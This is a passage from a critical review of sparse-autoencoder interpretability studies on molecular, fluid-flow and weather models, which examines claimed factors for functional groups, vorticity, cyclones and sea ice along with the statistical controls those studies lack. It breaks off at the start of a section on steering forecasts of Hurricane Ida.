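Cohen and colleagues trained their SAE on SMI-TED embeddings of 5 million molecules from PubChem, and it explained about 97% of the variance. For each of 14 functional groups, they trained a separate small classifier on each factor and each neuron, then compared the best F1 score from a factor with the best from a neuron. The last column below gives the F1 of a classifier that predicts the group is present in every molecule, calculated from how common the group is in the 5 million.

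| Group | Share of molecules | Best factor | Best neuron | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Triple-bonded carbon | 0.8% | 0.933 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

The factors have a large advantage over neurons for rare groups and almost none for the most common ones. For alkyl carbon, the best neuron does no better than always answering "yes", and the best factor barely improves on that.

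The gap for rare groups is partly due to the scoring, because false alarms lower F1 sharply when a group is rare. A neuron that is high on 90% of nitrates and 10% of other molecules would score only 0.02, so the measured neuron score of 0.056 does not mean that the neuron carries little information about nitrates. A sparse factor produces far fewer false alarms because it is exactly zero on most molecules. The scores are also the best of five test folds. Several equal simple fractions, such as 0.667 (2/3) for peroxides and 0.571 (4/7) for phosphoric acid, as they would if a fold held only a few examples. The perfect score for nitrate may rest on very few molecules.

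Varadi and colleagues looked for factors that are active on the symbols of a fragment and quiet elsewhere in the same string. Their score for a factor in one molecule is

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are its average activations inside and outside the fragment, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the whole string, and $p$ is the fraction of symbols in the fragment. This is the Pearson correlation between the activation and being inside the fragment, so a perfect detector scores 1.

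The SAE had the best detector for 25 of 31 fragments. Its highest scores were 0.46 for chlorine on an aromatic ring, 0.44 for nitrile (a carbon triple-bonded to nitrogen) and 0.42 for fluorine. A random rotation of the embedding scored 0.06 or less on each of these. But the random rotation scored higher than the SAE on isopropyl (0.49 against 0.20), amide (0.49 against 0.22) and ketone (0.44 against 0.18). The SAE's largest leads are on fragments with a distinctive symbol, such as `Cl`, `F` or `#`, and it scores lower than the random rotation on some fragments built from ordinary carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

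The scores for the embedding's original entries look wrong in this comparison. They are 0.00 on all 31 fragments, but a rotation only mixes those entries, so it should not produce a strong signal that none of them contains. The SAE's apparent lead over single neurons is unreliable until someone explains this.

Some factors depend on more than a symbol. In the six-layer model, one responds to fluorine on an aromatic carbon and only weakly to other fluorine, and another responds to the second nitrogen of a urea group. Kenneth and colleagues found many such factors in MolFormer by comparing its factors with about 5,000 patterns and keeping matches with an F1 of at least 0.5 on two separate sets of molecules. Factors for an atom in a particular setting were especially common in layers 6 and 9. MolFormer seems to represent an amide with one factor for C=O and another for C–N, and a carboxylic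 acid with the same C=O factor and one for C–O. Factors for whole groups did not clearly become more common in later layers, which Kenneth and colleagues take as a sign that the model may learn the contexts that appear in SMILES rather than all chemical contexts.

### Editing molecules with factors

SMI-TED can turn an edited embedding back into a string, so Cohen and colleagues could test how a factor affects the model's output by setting it to zero and decoding the result. Removing a carbonyl factor replaced the carbonyl group with a five-carbon chain and left the rest of the molecule intact. Removing an amine factor turned an amine into a methyl group, and removing a fluorine factor replaced the fluorine with a methyl group, a hydroxyl group or another halogen.

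They repeated this for the 2,501 factors that were active on 10,000 drug-like molecules. For 749 of them, at least some removals produced a different, valid molecule, while changing single neurons never did. However, Cohen and colleagues set factors to zero but neurons to their average value. A fairer control would remove random directions by the same amount. The edits are good evidence that some factors carry a specific group, which no correlation could establish, but weaker evidence of chemical understanding, since SMI-TED has to store every group somewhere to rebuild the string.

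SpaRE inserts groups at chosen places in a molecule. Li and colleagues use Group SELFIES, a notation in which one symbol can stand for a whole functional group. For each symbol, they find the factors that are consistently active just before the model writes it, typically about 15. They combine those factors' directions into one vector and add it to the embedding at the chosen step. On one benchmark, this put the requested atom or group in place 98.92% of the time, against 62.58% for the next-best method. All the molecules were valid at every layer and dictionary size tested, so their validity is probably due to the notation.

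The layer matters enormously. Editing at layer 0 succeeds 0.92% of the time, at layer 16 56.61%, and at layer 22 of 24 98.92%. Li and colleagues conclude that deeper layers encode local fragments. A simpler explanation is that layer 22 is almost at the output. Their own justification treats the edit as if it came directly before the output, where adding $\alpha v$ to the embedding raises the score of a symbol by

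$$\Delta \ell = \alpha\,(u \cdot v),$$

where $u$ is that symbol's output vector. If $v$ comes from moments when the model was about to write "nitro", adding it makes the model more likely to write "nitro". The method is a precise way to choose the next word, and the rest of the model still adapts the molecule around it. Simply swapping symbols in the string gave molecules that were much harder to make and had far fewer atoms with a permissible number of bonds. But the success rate says little about whether the factors represent the chemistry of a nitro group.

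### Continuous properties

Cohen and colleagues also compared SMI-TED's factors with 1,613 descriptors. On average, a descriptor had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.3 with 6.4 factors, 65.8 neurons and 1.1 principal components. They interpret the drop from 65.8 neurons to 6.4 factors as disentanglement.

A correlation of 0.3 is weak, since it accounts for only 9% of the variance in ranks. It is also a threshold that most sparse factors can hardly reach. If a factor is active on a share $p$ of molecules, its Spearman correlation with a continuous descriptor cannot exceed

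$$\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}.$$

With 80 of 6,144 factors active at a time, the average factor is active on 1.3% of molecules and has a ceiling of 0.20. Counting only the 2,501 factors that respond to the drug-like molecules raises the average to 3.2% and the ceiling to 0.30. A typical factor would therefore fail the test even if it ranked the heaviest molecules perfectly. Sparsity alone explains much of the drop from 65.8 to 6.4.

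The ceiling does not apply to descriptors that are zero for most molecules, and the strongest matches are largely with descriptors of this kind. The best match, with a correlation of 0.89, is with a sum over triple-bonded carbons. The second, at 0.85, is with the total surface area of atoms whose refractivity (a measure of how they respond to light) lies in a narrow band. The third, at 0.75, is with a descriptor that depends on three-membered rings. All three descriptors are continuous in form but mostly count particular atoms or rings, so they belong with the evidence on substructures.

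Kenneth and colleagues trained linear probes on the code of MolFormer's SAE to predict laboratory measurements of lipophilicity. No single factor represented this property. The most influential factors included one for aromatic carbons, which raised the prediction, and one for carboxylic acids, which lowered it. Across their prediction tasks, removing the three most influential factors barely affected the probes, but removing 512 or more had a noticeable effect. Lipophilicity therefore seems to be spread over many factors for atoms and functional groups, much as the standard logP formula adds up contributions from atom types.

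The strongest evidence that factors can influence a continuous property comes from SpaRE. Li and colleagues divided molecules at a logP of 2 and selected about 30 factors that were active on every molecule on one side and weak on every molecule on the other. Adding the factors' combined direction at layer 10 while the model wrote a molecule raised or lowered the logP of its output, by an amount that depended on the strength of the edit. The effect is causal, but it comes from a group of factors chosen using labels, and the model could produce it just by writing more or fewer polar groups.

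Li and colleagues call this control of solubility, although logP measures lipophilicity, not how much of a substance dissolves. They also report that nine factors predict with 88% accuracy whether a molecule is soluble, compared with 93% for all the factors. The language model Gemini named the three most important "Polarity", "Hydrophilic Groups" and "Ionic Nature". But these factors come from text descriptions of the molecules, and when the model under study writes 3-sulfolactic acid, the words "sulfo", "lactic" and "acid" in the prompt strongly activate the relevant factors. A factor named "Ionic Nature" might therefore respond to words about ions.

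### Toxicity, drug targets and the missing controls

Toxicity to mitochondria depends on biology as well as structure, so it is a harder test. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,742 molecules, of which 14.1% were toxic. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.606 with factors and 0.603 with neurons, compared with about 0.14 for random guessing. In the classifiers, 19 of 6,144 factors (0.31%) and 213 of 768 neurons (27.7%) were statistically significant. The paper gives these shares as 0.003% and 0.277%, which don't match the counts.

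This is weaker evidence that a small set of factors can predict toxicity than it seems. The score of 0.606 comes from a classifier that used all 6,144 factors, not just the 19. That classifier had more inputs than molecules, which makes ordinary p-values unreliable. Even if none of the factors mattered, a valid test at $p < 0.05$ would pick out about 307 of them. Retraining on the 19 factors alone and testing on new molecules would show whether they are enough to predict toxicity.

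Cohen and colleagues also describe a factor that responds strongly to three compounds that all act on the three main types of opioid receptor. Two of the compounds have similar structures, and the third is quite different. The largest structure shared by all three also occurs in 247 other molecules, so it cannot explain the factor by itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model has captured something about pharmacological function.

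Three molecules is a very small sample, and the search favored factors with few molecules. For every factor, Cohen and colleagues listed the drug targets shared by all its strongly activating molecules, then chose the factor with the longest list. Each additional molecule can only shorten the list. With thousands of factors, some will also group related drugs by chance. The evidence for an opioid factor would be stronger if the factor also picked out opioid compounds in a new dataset.

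Cohen and colleagues compared their factors only with neurons, principal components and a similar factorisation method, and acknowledged that stronger baselines are needed. They did not test how well fingerprints or descriptors predict toxicity, though such baselines can be hard to beat. On 30 sets of measured drug activities, Varadi and colleagues found an average error of 1.057 with the original embeddings, 0.730 with SAE factors and 0.689 with fingerprints. When Kenneth and colleagues tested MolFormer, SAE codes scored best on 16 of 21 drug-property tasks, but often by only a small margin over fingerprints. The SAE results also came from different layers for different tasks, which gave the SAE codes more chances to score best. For lipophilicity, the error was 0.75 with SAE codes and 0.81 with fingerprints, on a random split rather than the stricter scaffold-disjoint one.

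Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Kenneth and colleagues repeated their analysis on an untrained network, the control that changed the conclusions about SynFlowNet. An untrained network might well yield a chlorine factor too, but a factor for the second nitrogen of a urea group or for fluorine only on aromatic rings would be more surprising. SMI-TED and the MolFormer version are publicly available, so researchers could randomise the models' weights and look for these factors.

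## Do factors in fluid-flow models follow vortices and other flow structures?

Unlike a molecule's weight, a fluid's velocity varies across space and time, so researchers can check where and when a factor is active as well as how strongly. SAE studies of learned flow simulators have reached very different conclusions. One group concluded that the factors of a small graph network correspond to physical flow structures, while another found that the factors of a much larger model changed roles from one moment to the next.

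### A flow simulator on a mesh

Engineers usually simulate a fluid by covering space with a mesh of points and solving the equations of motion at each one, which is slow. In *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020) trained a graph network, MeshGraphNets, to imitate such simulations. Each mesh point starts with the fluid's local momentum and a label for its type (open fluid, wall, or inflow/outflow). Each link between neighbouring points carries the displacement from one to the other. An encoder turns these into an embedding of 128 numbers for each point and each link, and several rounds of message passing update the embeddings. A decoder then converts each point's embedding into the change in momentum over the next time step. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a whole simulation. For water flowing past a cylinder, on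 meshes of about 1,900 points, a step took 21 milliseconds, compared with 820 for the solver that supplied the training data.

The usual reference quantity is vorticity, the local rate of spin. In two dimensions, with velocity $u$ along $x$ and $v$ along $y$, it is

$$\omega = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u}{\partial y}.$$

Vorticity is not among the network's inputs, but one round of message passing gives each point the neighbouring velocities needed to estimate it. If the fluid one millimetre above a point moves 3 cm/s faster, then $\partial u/\partial y$, one of the terms in vorticity, is about 30 per second. Computing such gradients should also help the network predict the flow, because the equations of motion contain them. A factor for vorticity would therefore reflect more computation than a factor for chlorine does in a chemistry model, but it would still require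 only information from nearby points.

Vorticity can be high where nothing swirls, as in the sliding layers described earlier. *Rortex A New Vortex Vector Definition and Vorticity Tensor and Vector Decompositions* (2018) gives the example of flow along a flat plate. The same is true along walls in general, because fluid sticks to a solid surface but moves at nearly full speed a short distance away.

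*Enstrophy* is the total of squared vorticity over the whole flow, $\mathcal{E} = \int \omega^2 \, dA$. It is a single number at each moment that measures how much rotation and shear the flow contains, but not where they are.

### Flow past a cylinder

When water flows past a cylinder fast enough, vortices break away from alternate sides and drift downstream in a repeating pattern. Hu and Liu (2025) studied this flow in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a MeshGraphNets model with nine rounds of message passing (Pfaff and colleagues chose 15), froze it, and trained an SAE with 1,024 factors and an L1 penalty on the final embeddings of the mesh points.

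They ranked the factors separately by the variance, average size, and entropy of their activations. Entropy is high when the values are spread evenly over a histogram. For each ranking, they added up the top factors' activations at every point and selected the points with the highest totals. They then compared these points with the 10% of points that had the highest vorticity at that moment.

| How the points were selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
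|---|---|---|---|
| SAE factors ranked by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| SAE factors ranked by average size | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| SAE factors ranked by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Length of the embedding | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Random points | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The ratio of recall to precision implies that each method selected about three quarters as many points as there were high-vorticity points, so even a perfect selection of that size would have had an F1 of only 0.85. On a mesh of average size, each method selected about 140 points. About 98 of these had high vorticity with the best SAE rankings, compared with 90 with embedding length, 80 with principal components and 14 with random selection.

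The SAE's advantage over the simplest baseline is about eight points in 140, and Hu and Liu don't report how much the scores vary between simulations. In their table, the entropy ranking only ties with embedding length, although they write that it beats every baseline without an SAE. The close scores are unsurprising because activations are never negative and a longer embedding generally needs larger activations to rebuild it, so a sum over the most active factors tends to follow the embedding's length.

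Because many factors are added together, the table also has no scores for individual factors. The total could match high vorticity even if one factor responded to the cylinder's surface, another to the channel walls and a third to the wake. Hu and Liu do map three individual factors, chosen from the ten with the largest average activation, and each is active in a different part of the flow. They conclude that the SAE separates distinct physical phenomena, but they didn't score any of the three against vorticity or another flow quantity.

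The locations of the selected points suggest another explanation. The 20 most active points were on the cylinder's surface. The selection spread to the inlet, the outlet and the walls at 85 points, and filled the wake only at 300. Hu and Liu read this order as a physical hierarchy of importance. But the network receives a label for walls, inlets and outlets as input, and vorticity is high along solid surfaces. Factors that mark boundaries would therefore score well in this test without responding to a vortex. Scoring only the points in open fluid, or adding a baseline that selects points near a wall, would show how much of the 0.60 comes from boundaries. An untrained network would also be a useful control, since it receives the same labels.

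### Shifting the wake in time

A learned simulator can produce accurate vortices at the wrong time because small frequency errors add up. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization in Graph-Based CFD Surrogates*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) tried to correct this *phase drift* by editing the factors of a frozen cylinder-flow model.

The method relies on pairs of factors that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. If one follows $\cos\theta$ and the other $\sin\theta$, a rotation by $\Delta$ moves both forward in the cycle without changing the size of the oscillation:

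$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\Delta & -\sin\Delta \\ \sin\Delta & \cos\Delta \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta \\ \sin\theta \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} \cos(\theta+\Delta) \\ \sin(\theta+\Delta) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Hu and colleagues averaged each factor over the mesh, estimated its phase at each moment, and kept four to eight suitable pairs of factors. They compressed each factor's activity over the mesh into eight spatial patterns and rotated the strengths of those patterns by an angle $\Delta$ that could change smoothly over time. To set this angle, they fitted eight numbers per pair to bring the decoded velocities close to a target. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to principal components and to the raw embedding. They also tried three fixed edits of single SAE factors, of the kind common in work on language models.

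| Edit | Error removed, whole flow | Error removed, wake |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of SAE factors | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw embedding entries | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Adding a constant to factors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiplying factors by a constant | −118.6% | −81.4% |
| Holding factors at a constant | −494.1% | −149.6% |

The fixed edits were unlikely to work, since multiplying an oscillation by a constant doesn't shift it in time. The score of −118.6% is still odd, because multiplying by 1 would have left the flow unchanged and scored 0%. The fitting procedure must have produced edits that were worse than making no change.

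The comparison with principal components is more informative. Hu and colleagues chose the settings and measured the results on the same simulation, which would normally be a concern, but the SAE's worst result across the 15 settings they tried still beat the best result for principal components. The SAE removed between 21.3% and 26.1% of the error. However, its 1,024 factors form about 524,000 possible pairs to choose from, compared with about 8,000 for the 128 principal components. Testing a random dictionary of 1,024 directions would show whether the larger number of pairs alone explains the gap.

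It is less clear that the method corrects real drift. The target was the simulator's own output shifted by eight frames, about a third of a cycle, so shifting the output by the same amount would have removed all of the error. The SAE correction left much of it. Hu and colleagues divide the remaining error by the typical size of the target signal and get 0.99, where predicting zero everywhere would score 1. They describe the SAE as the only representation that brings the flow closer to the target than no edit, but by their own figures the other two rotations do so as well.

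As evidence about factors, the experiment shows that some of them oscillate with the vortices and that editing them changes the wake more than the rest of the flow. In one pair, the two factors were about 89 degrees apart, almost exactly a quarter of a cycle. Such pairs are to be expected in any description of a pattern that moves downstream, because a travelling wave is the sum of two fixed patterns a quarter of a cycle apart:

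$$\cos(kx - \theta) = \cos kx \,\cos\theta + \sin kx \,\sin\theta .$$

The SAE is also not very sparse. About 87.6% of its activations are zero, which leaves roughly 127 active factors for an embedding of 128 numbers. With that many, the SAE could reconstruct the embedding well without finding meaningful directions, so the better steering is stronger evidence than the sparsity that its factors are meaningful.

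### Walrus and enstrophy

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation, from astrophysics to acoustics. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on the middle one of the model's 40 blocks, following an approach first used on a weather model. The SAE has 22,528 factors, of which 32 are active at a time in each patch of the flow. Other researchers have steered Walrus without an SAE.

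They chose a simple test case from the model's training data, a two-dimensional shear flow in which neighbouring bands of fluid slide past each other. The boundaries between the bands become unstable and roll up into vortices. For one reference simulation, they summed each factor's activation over the whole flow at each moment and calculated its Spearman correlation with enstrophy. The best factor reached 0.85. To judge whether that could be chance, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times. The 99th percentile of the resulting correlations was 0.30.

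About 10% of the factors exceeded this threshold (6% according to a figure caption), which would be well over a thousand. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald take this to mean that enstrophy doesn't single out particular factors. They then looked at where the best ones were active. Some stayed on one side of a boundary between bands, some filled the middle of a band, and others were active in scattered spots. At an early moment, the ten factors that ranked highest over all simulations had very similar patterns in two simulations with different viscosities, but the patterns later became less alike. One factor was active over a large area in the centre of the reference simulation throughout, but in another simulation it did so only in the first snapshot. Vortices of similar shape did not reliably activate the same factors, and in a third simulation even the best factors showed no coherent pattern.

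Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that the factors do not map cleanly onto standard physical decompositions. They judged the patterns by eye, and they add that the mismatch could come from the SAE, the choice of layer or the ranking by enstrophy. The early resemblance may only reflect similar inputs, because the two simulations had just begun to develop.

### A match with enstrophy can be a match with time

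The threshold of 0.30 is too low because enstrophy changes smoothly over time and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, tested shuffling on pairs of independent simulated populations. At the usual 5% significance level, a valid test would call 5% of these pairs related, but the shuffle test flagged 30% to 92%, depending on the kind of population.

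A rough calculation for Walrus supports the same conclusion. The p-value that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald report for their best factor corresponds to about 110 moments. If the factor and enstrophy each have a correlation of 0.95 with their own previous value, those moments are equivalent to only about six independent ones. Around a quarter of unrelated factors would then exceed a correlation of 0.30 with enstrophy by chance, so finding 10% above it would be no evidence of a link. A correlation of 0.85 would still be unusual for any one unrelated factor, but less so for the best of 22,528.

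This particular flow has a more basic problem. No outside force drives the fluid, and its edges wrap around, so fluid leaving on one side returns on the other. Under those conditions the two-dimensional equations of motion give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \omega^2 \, dA = -2\nu \int |\nabla \omega|^2 \, dA ,$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity. The right-hand side is never positive, so apart from numerical error enstrophy falls from the start of the simulation to the end. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, and the ranks of a steadily falling series are just the time steps in reverse. Within one simulation, a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy is therefore the same thing as a correlation of −0.85 with time. Any factor that fades as the flow develops would score as well, whether it responds to rotation, to sharp boundaries between bands, or to something else that viscosity gradually smooths away.

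Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, describe two valid alternatives to shuffling, but neither can support this result. The first shifts one series in time, and is guaranteed to be valid only if at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout. Neither enstrophy that only falls nor a factor that falls with it is stationary. The second compares correlations within a run to correlations between runs, but a factor from one simulation would have the same Spearman correlation with the enstrophy of any other simulation of equal length, because the enstrophy ranks are identical.

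A better test would compare simulations at the same time step, such as step 40, to see whether the factor is more active in those with more enstrophy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained their SAE on 112 simulations, so the data for this exist. They report a best correlation of 0.88 over all simulations. If that figure pools time steps from different runs, it partly reflects differences between simulations, but it also reflects changes over time. In a second ranking, apparently against the rate at which enstrophy changes, the best correlation was 0.50 and the threshold was 0.48. That rate need not rise or fall steadily, so it is less tied to time, and the match is much weaker.

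The same difficulty arises in simpler networks. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on small networks, each meant to solve one equation in one dimension of space, where there are no vortices. Each network takes only a position $x$ and a time $t$ as inputs. Their strongest match, a correlation of 0.951, was with $x - 30t$, the coordinate that moves with a wave travelling at speed 30, in a network whose solution was wrong by about 95%. Patil and colleagues infer that the network had learned the equation's basic invariant despite failing to solve it. But if $x$ and $t$ vary over similar ranges, $x - 30t$ is almost entirely determined by the input $t$.

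They also removed single factors and found that the output changed where the factor had been active, which they present as causal evidence. In these networks the output is a linear function of the edited layer, so the change is the factor's activation multiplied by a constant and has to appear where the factor was active.

### Why the verdicts differ

Differences between the flows explain part of the disagreement. The wake behind a cylinder repeats the same structures in the same places every cycle, so a factor tied to a place, such as the region just behind the cylinder, will look consistent over time. In the shear flow, which never repeats, vortices form, drift and fade, so a factor tied to a place or to an early stage of the flow will seem to change its role.

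The SAEs also differ greatly in sparsity. About one factor in eight is active at each point in the cylinder model, compared with one in 700 in Walrus. Very sparse factors are more likely to each cover only part of a continuous range of shapes, with one responding to a young vortex and another to the same vortex when it is older or has turned. So when one factor stops responding to a vortex, another could be starting to. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined factors one at a time, so they could not have detected a group that follows vortices together.

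But the two groups differed most in what they required of a match. Hu and Liu asked whether a sum of top factors finds high-vorticity points better than other simple methods do. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald asked whether a single factor keeps the same role across moments and simulations, which is a much harder test. Their best factor easily passed the numerical threshold they had set, but they still declined to call it an enstrophy factor. Nobody has applied their standard to the cylinder model, although its dataset is well suited to this because the cylinder's size and position vary across 100 test simulations. If a factor followed a vortex downstream and did the same behind a cylinder in another position, neither the boundary labels nor a fixed place on the mesh could explain the match.

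## Do factors in a weather model follow storms, sea ice and the seasons?

Tropical cyclones are vortices that travel across oceans, and meteorologists record their positions every six hours. These records make it possible to test whether one factor in a weather model follows a vortex wherever it forms and goes, which nobody has tested on the cylinder flow. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran such a test on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. They found a factor that is active on cyclones in every major ocean basin. Raising or lowering it during a forecast made the predicted hurricane stronger or weaker. Their evidence about sea ice is much weaker, because any two quantities with a yearly cycle tend to be correlated.

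### How GraphCast works

GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, its state six hours ago, and the time of day and year. Feeding its predictions back in extends the forecast to ten days. It was trained on ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which estimates past weather by combining a physics-based model with historical observations.

GraphCast's encoder transfers weather data from a latitude–longitude grid to a mesh covering the globe. The network then runs 16 rounds of message passing on the mesh, and a decoder maps the result back to the grid. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, gives $10 \times 4^6 + 2 = 40{,}962$ nodes. GraphCast keeps the links from every stage, so the 12 original corners have links about 7,000 km long, while most nodes have only short ones.

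MacMillan and Ouellette trained a TopK SAE on the embeddings after layer 8, halfway through the message passing. Each node's embedding has 512 numbers, and the SAE represents it with 32 active factors out of 4,096. The training set had 2.39 billion embeddings from forty years of six-hourly weather data, so they avoided the data shortage of the SynFlowNet study.

### Cyclones, rivers and blocking

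MacMillan and Ouellette took their labels from a dataset in which people had outlined cyclones and two other kinds of weather event on maps. They trained a separate logistic probe on each factor to distinguish nodes inside a cyclone from all others. The best factor, number 3243, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron, which they call essentially random.

Nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so the whole mesh typically has about four cyclone nodes at any moment. If factor 3243 has equal precision and recall, it marks about four nodes, two of them correctly, which is impressive. The neuron's low score, like those for rare functional groups in SMI-TED, may be largely due to false alarms. A neuron that was high on every cyclone node and on just 2% of the others would score 0.01.

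Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained new SAEs of the same design and compared them with official records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In their main SAE, the best layer 8 factor had a median F1 of 0.51 across moments, and the next best had 0.20. Around each storm, the best factor's activation also correlated with how far the air pressure was below normal for that place and time of year, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.64. The factor was weak when Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019 and strong once the storm had organised, so it seems to respond more to mature cyclones than to young ones.

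They also compared each layer's best factor with the storm's position six hours later. Up to layer 7, the factor matched the storm's present position at least as well as its later one, but from layer 8 onward it matched the later position better. A factor that only copied its input would match the present position best at every layer, so this is good evidence that the factors in later layers reflect GraphCast's forecast.

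*Atmospheric rivers*, long narrow bands of moist air, are easier than cyclones to detect without an SAE. The best neuron had an F1 of 0.30, which beat one of the SAEs MacMillan and Ouellette tried but not the others. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, explains that a river's strength can be calculated from wind and humidity, both of which GraphCast predicts. Rivers also cover more of the globe than cyclones, so false alarms lower F1 less. River factor 1820 seems to respond to the transport of water vapour, not just to moist air. According to Liu and colleagues, Mathai and others (2026) found river factors in GraphCast that follow a river's intensity and persist through the layers.

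No factor in any of the SAEs matched atmospheric *blocking*, where a nearly stationary high-pressure system diverts the weather around it for days. The best F1 was 0.1. This may be because blocking is defined partly by its persistence, and GraphCast's input covers only two moments, six hours apart.

### Seasons and sea ice

MacMillan and Ouellette averaged each factor's activation over the globe and measured how strongly the average oscillated at different periods. They found peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year. A factor for daytime conditions on land can produce the half-day peak, because it is active when the sun is over one continent and again when it is over another on the far side of the globe. Similarly, a factor for winter weather can produce the half-year peak, because it is active during each hemisphere's winter. GraphCast receives the time of day and year as inputs,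 so it doesn't have to learn these cycles.

Two of the yearly factors follow the extent of sea ice, factor 1710 in the Arctic and factor 1437 in the Antarctic. They are more surprising than the other yearly factors because ice extent is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore suggest that the model infers it, though they stress that they have shown only a correlation.

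Such a correlation is very easy to get. If two quantities follow smooth yearly cycles and one lags the other by $\delta$ months, their correlation is

$$r = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi\delta}{12}\right),$$

which is 0.87 for a lag of one month. Among 4,096 factors, it would be odd if none peaked close to the month when the ice does. Seasons also dominate at least one other weather model. Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied principal component analysis to a small version of Microsoft's model Aurora. The largest component, with 24.1% of the variance, separated winter from summer, whereas stormy and calm days overlapped.

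The match might mean little, because ice extent depends mostly on the time of year. Arctic ice covers about 15 million square kilometres in March and 5 million in September. If the cycle between them is smooth and the extent typically differs from the average for the date by 0.5 million square kilometres, a factor that depended only on the date could have a correlation of 0.99 with ice extent. Such a factor would contain no information about whether there was more or less ice than usual.

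To test for that information, one can subtract each calendar day's average over all years $\bar{x}(\text{day})$, from both the factor and the ice extent:

$$x'(\text{year}, \text{day}) = x(\text{year}, \text{day}) - \bar{x}(\text{day}).$$

Liu and colleagues did much the same for air pressure. One should also remove the long-term trend, because Arctic ice has shrunk while the climate has warmed. If the remaining values still correlate, the factor follows more than the season. For example, an Arctic ice factor should have been unusually low in September 2012, when the ice reached a record low.

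Even then, the factor might just follow air temperature, which is one of the model's inputs. Air just above open water rarely gets far below freezing, while air above ice can be tens of degrees colder, so very cold air over the sea is a strong sign of ice. A fair baseline would predict ice extent from air temperature alone.

### What an untrained GraphCast produces

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights, a control missing from the SynFlowNet study. This SAE's factors also had daily and seasonal peaks, so the peaks are not evidence of anything GraphCast learned. They compared the 20 most active factors from each network by eye. The trained network's factors looked much more like weather, while most of the random network's factors marked fixed regions of the globe.

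This comparison is suggestive but qualitative, and it may have missed the most interesting factors. Cyclones cover so little of the globe that a cyclone factor is unlikely to be among the 20 most active. A stronger test would be to run the cyclone probes on the random network's factors and see how close the best one comes to 0.48. Sea ice needs the same test, because a factor that marks the Arctic and varies with the seasons could look like an ice factor even in an untrained network.

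*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies models that represent each ten-metre patch of land by an embedding computed from satellite images. For one of these models, AlphaEarth, 88% of SAE factors matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, and most matched none. The median entry of the raw embedding matched 12. An SAE with its decoder directions frozen at random values was similarly selective, so Benson and colleagues attribute the apparent disentangling to sparsity. Learning the directions did improve reconstruction, leaving one-eighth as much variance unexplained.

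### Factors that follow the mesh

Some factors of the trained GraphCast follow its mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette attribute them to the uneven links, since nodes with long-range links play a different role from the rest. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, looked for such factors in the same SAE by rotating the input weather around the globe by five different angles. They scored each factor by

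$$s = r_{\text{stays}} - r_{\text{follows}},$$

where $r_{\text{stays}}$ is the correlation between the factor's new map and its old one, and $r_{\text{follows}}$ is the correlation with the old map after rotating it along with the weather. Six factors scored at least 0.5 at every angle.

Setting one of the six factors to zero raised the error of two-day forecasts by 19%. The forecasts were of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, a standard measure of large-scale weather, and their error grew by an average of 1.5 metres across six start dates. Removing a factor that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Many of the other mesh factors had smaller effects.

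So a factor can be important to the forecast without matching any physical quantity, though it is less clear what the factor does. Gu and Last suggest that mesh factors might help carry information between regions, but their preliminary test found no sign of this. The factor might instead supply a nearly constant offset that later layers rely on. Setting it to zero would then damage the forecast even if it contained no information about the weather. Holding it at its average value instead would test this explanation.

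### Steering Hurricane Ida

A factor that is active on hurricanes could be a crude detector of strong rotation. To find out how GraphCast uses factor 3243, MacMillan and Ouellette edited it in forecasts of Hurricane Ida that started on 28 August 2021, when the storm was rapidly strengthening.

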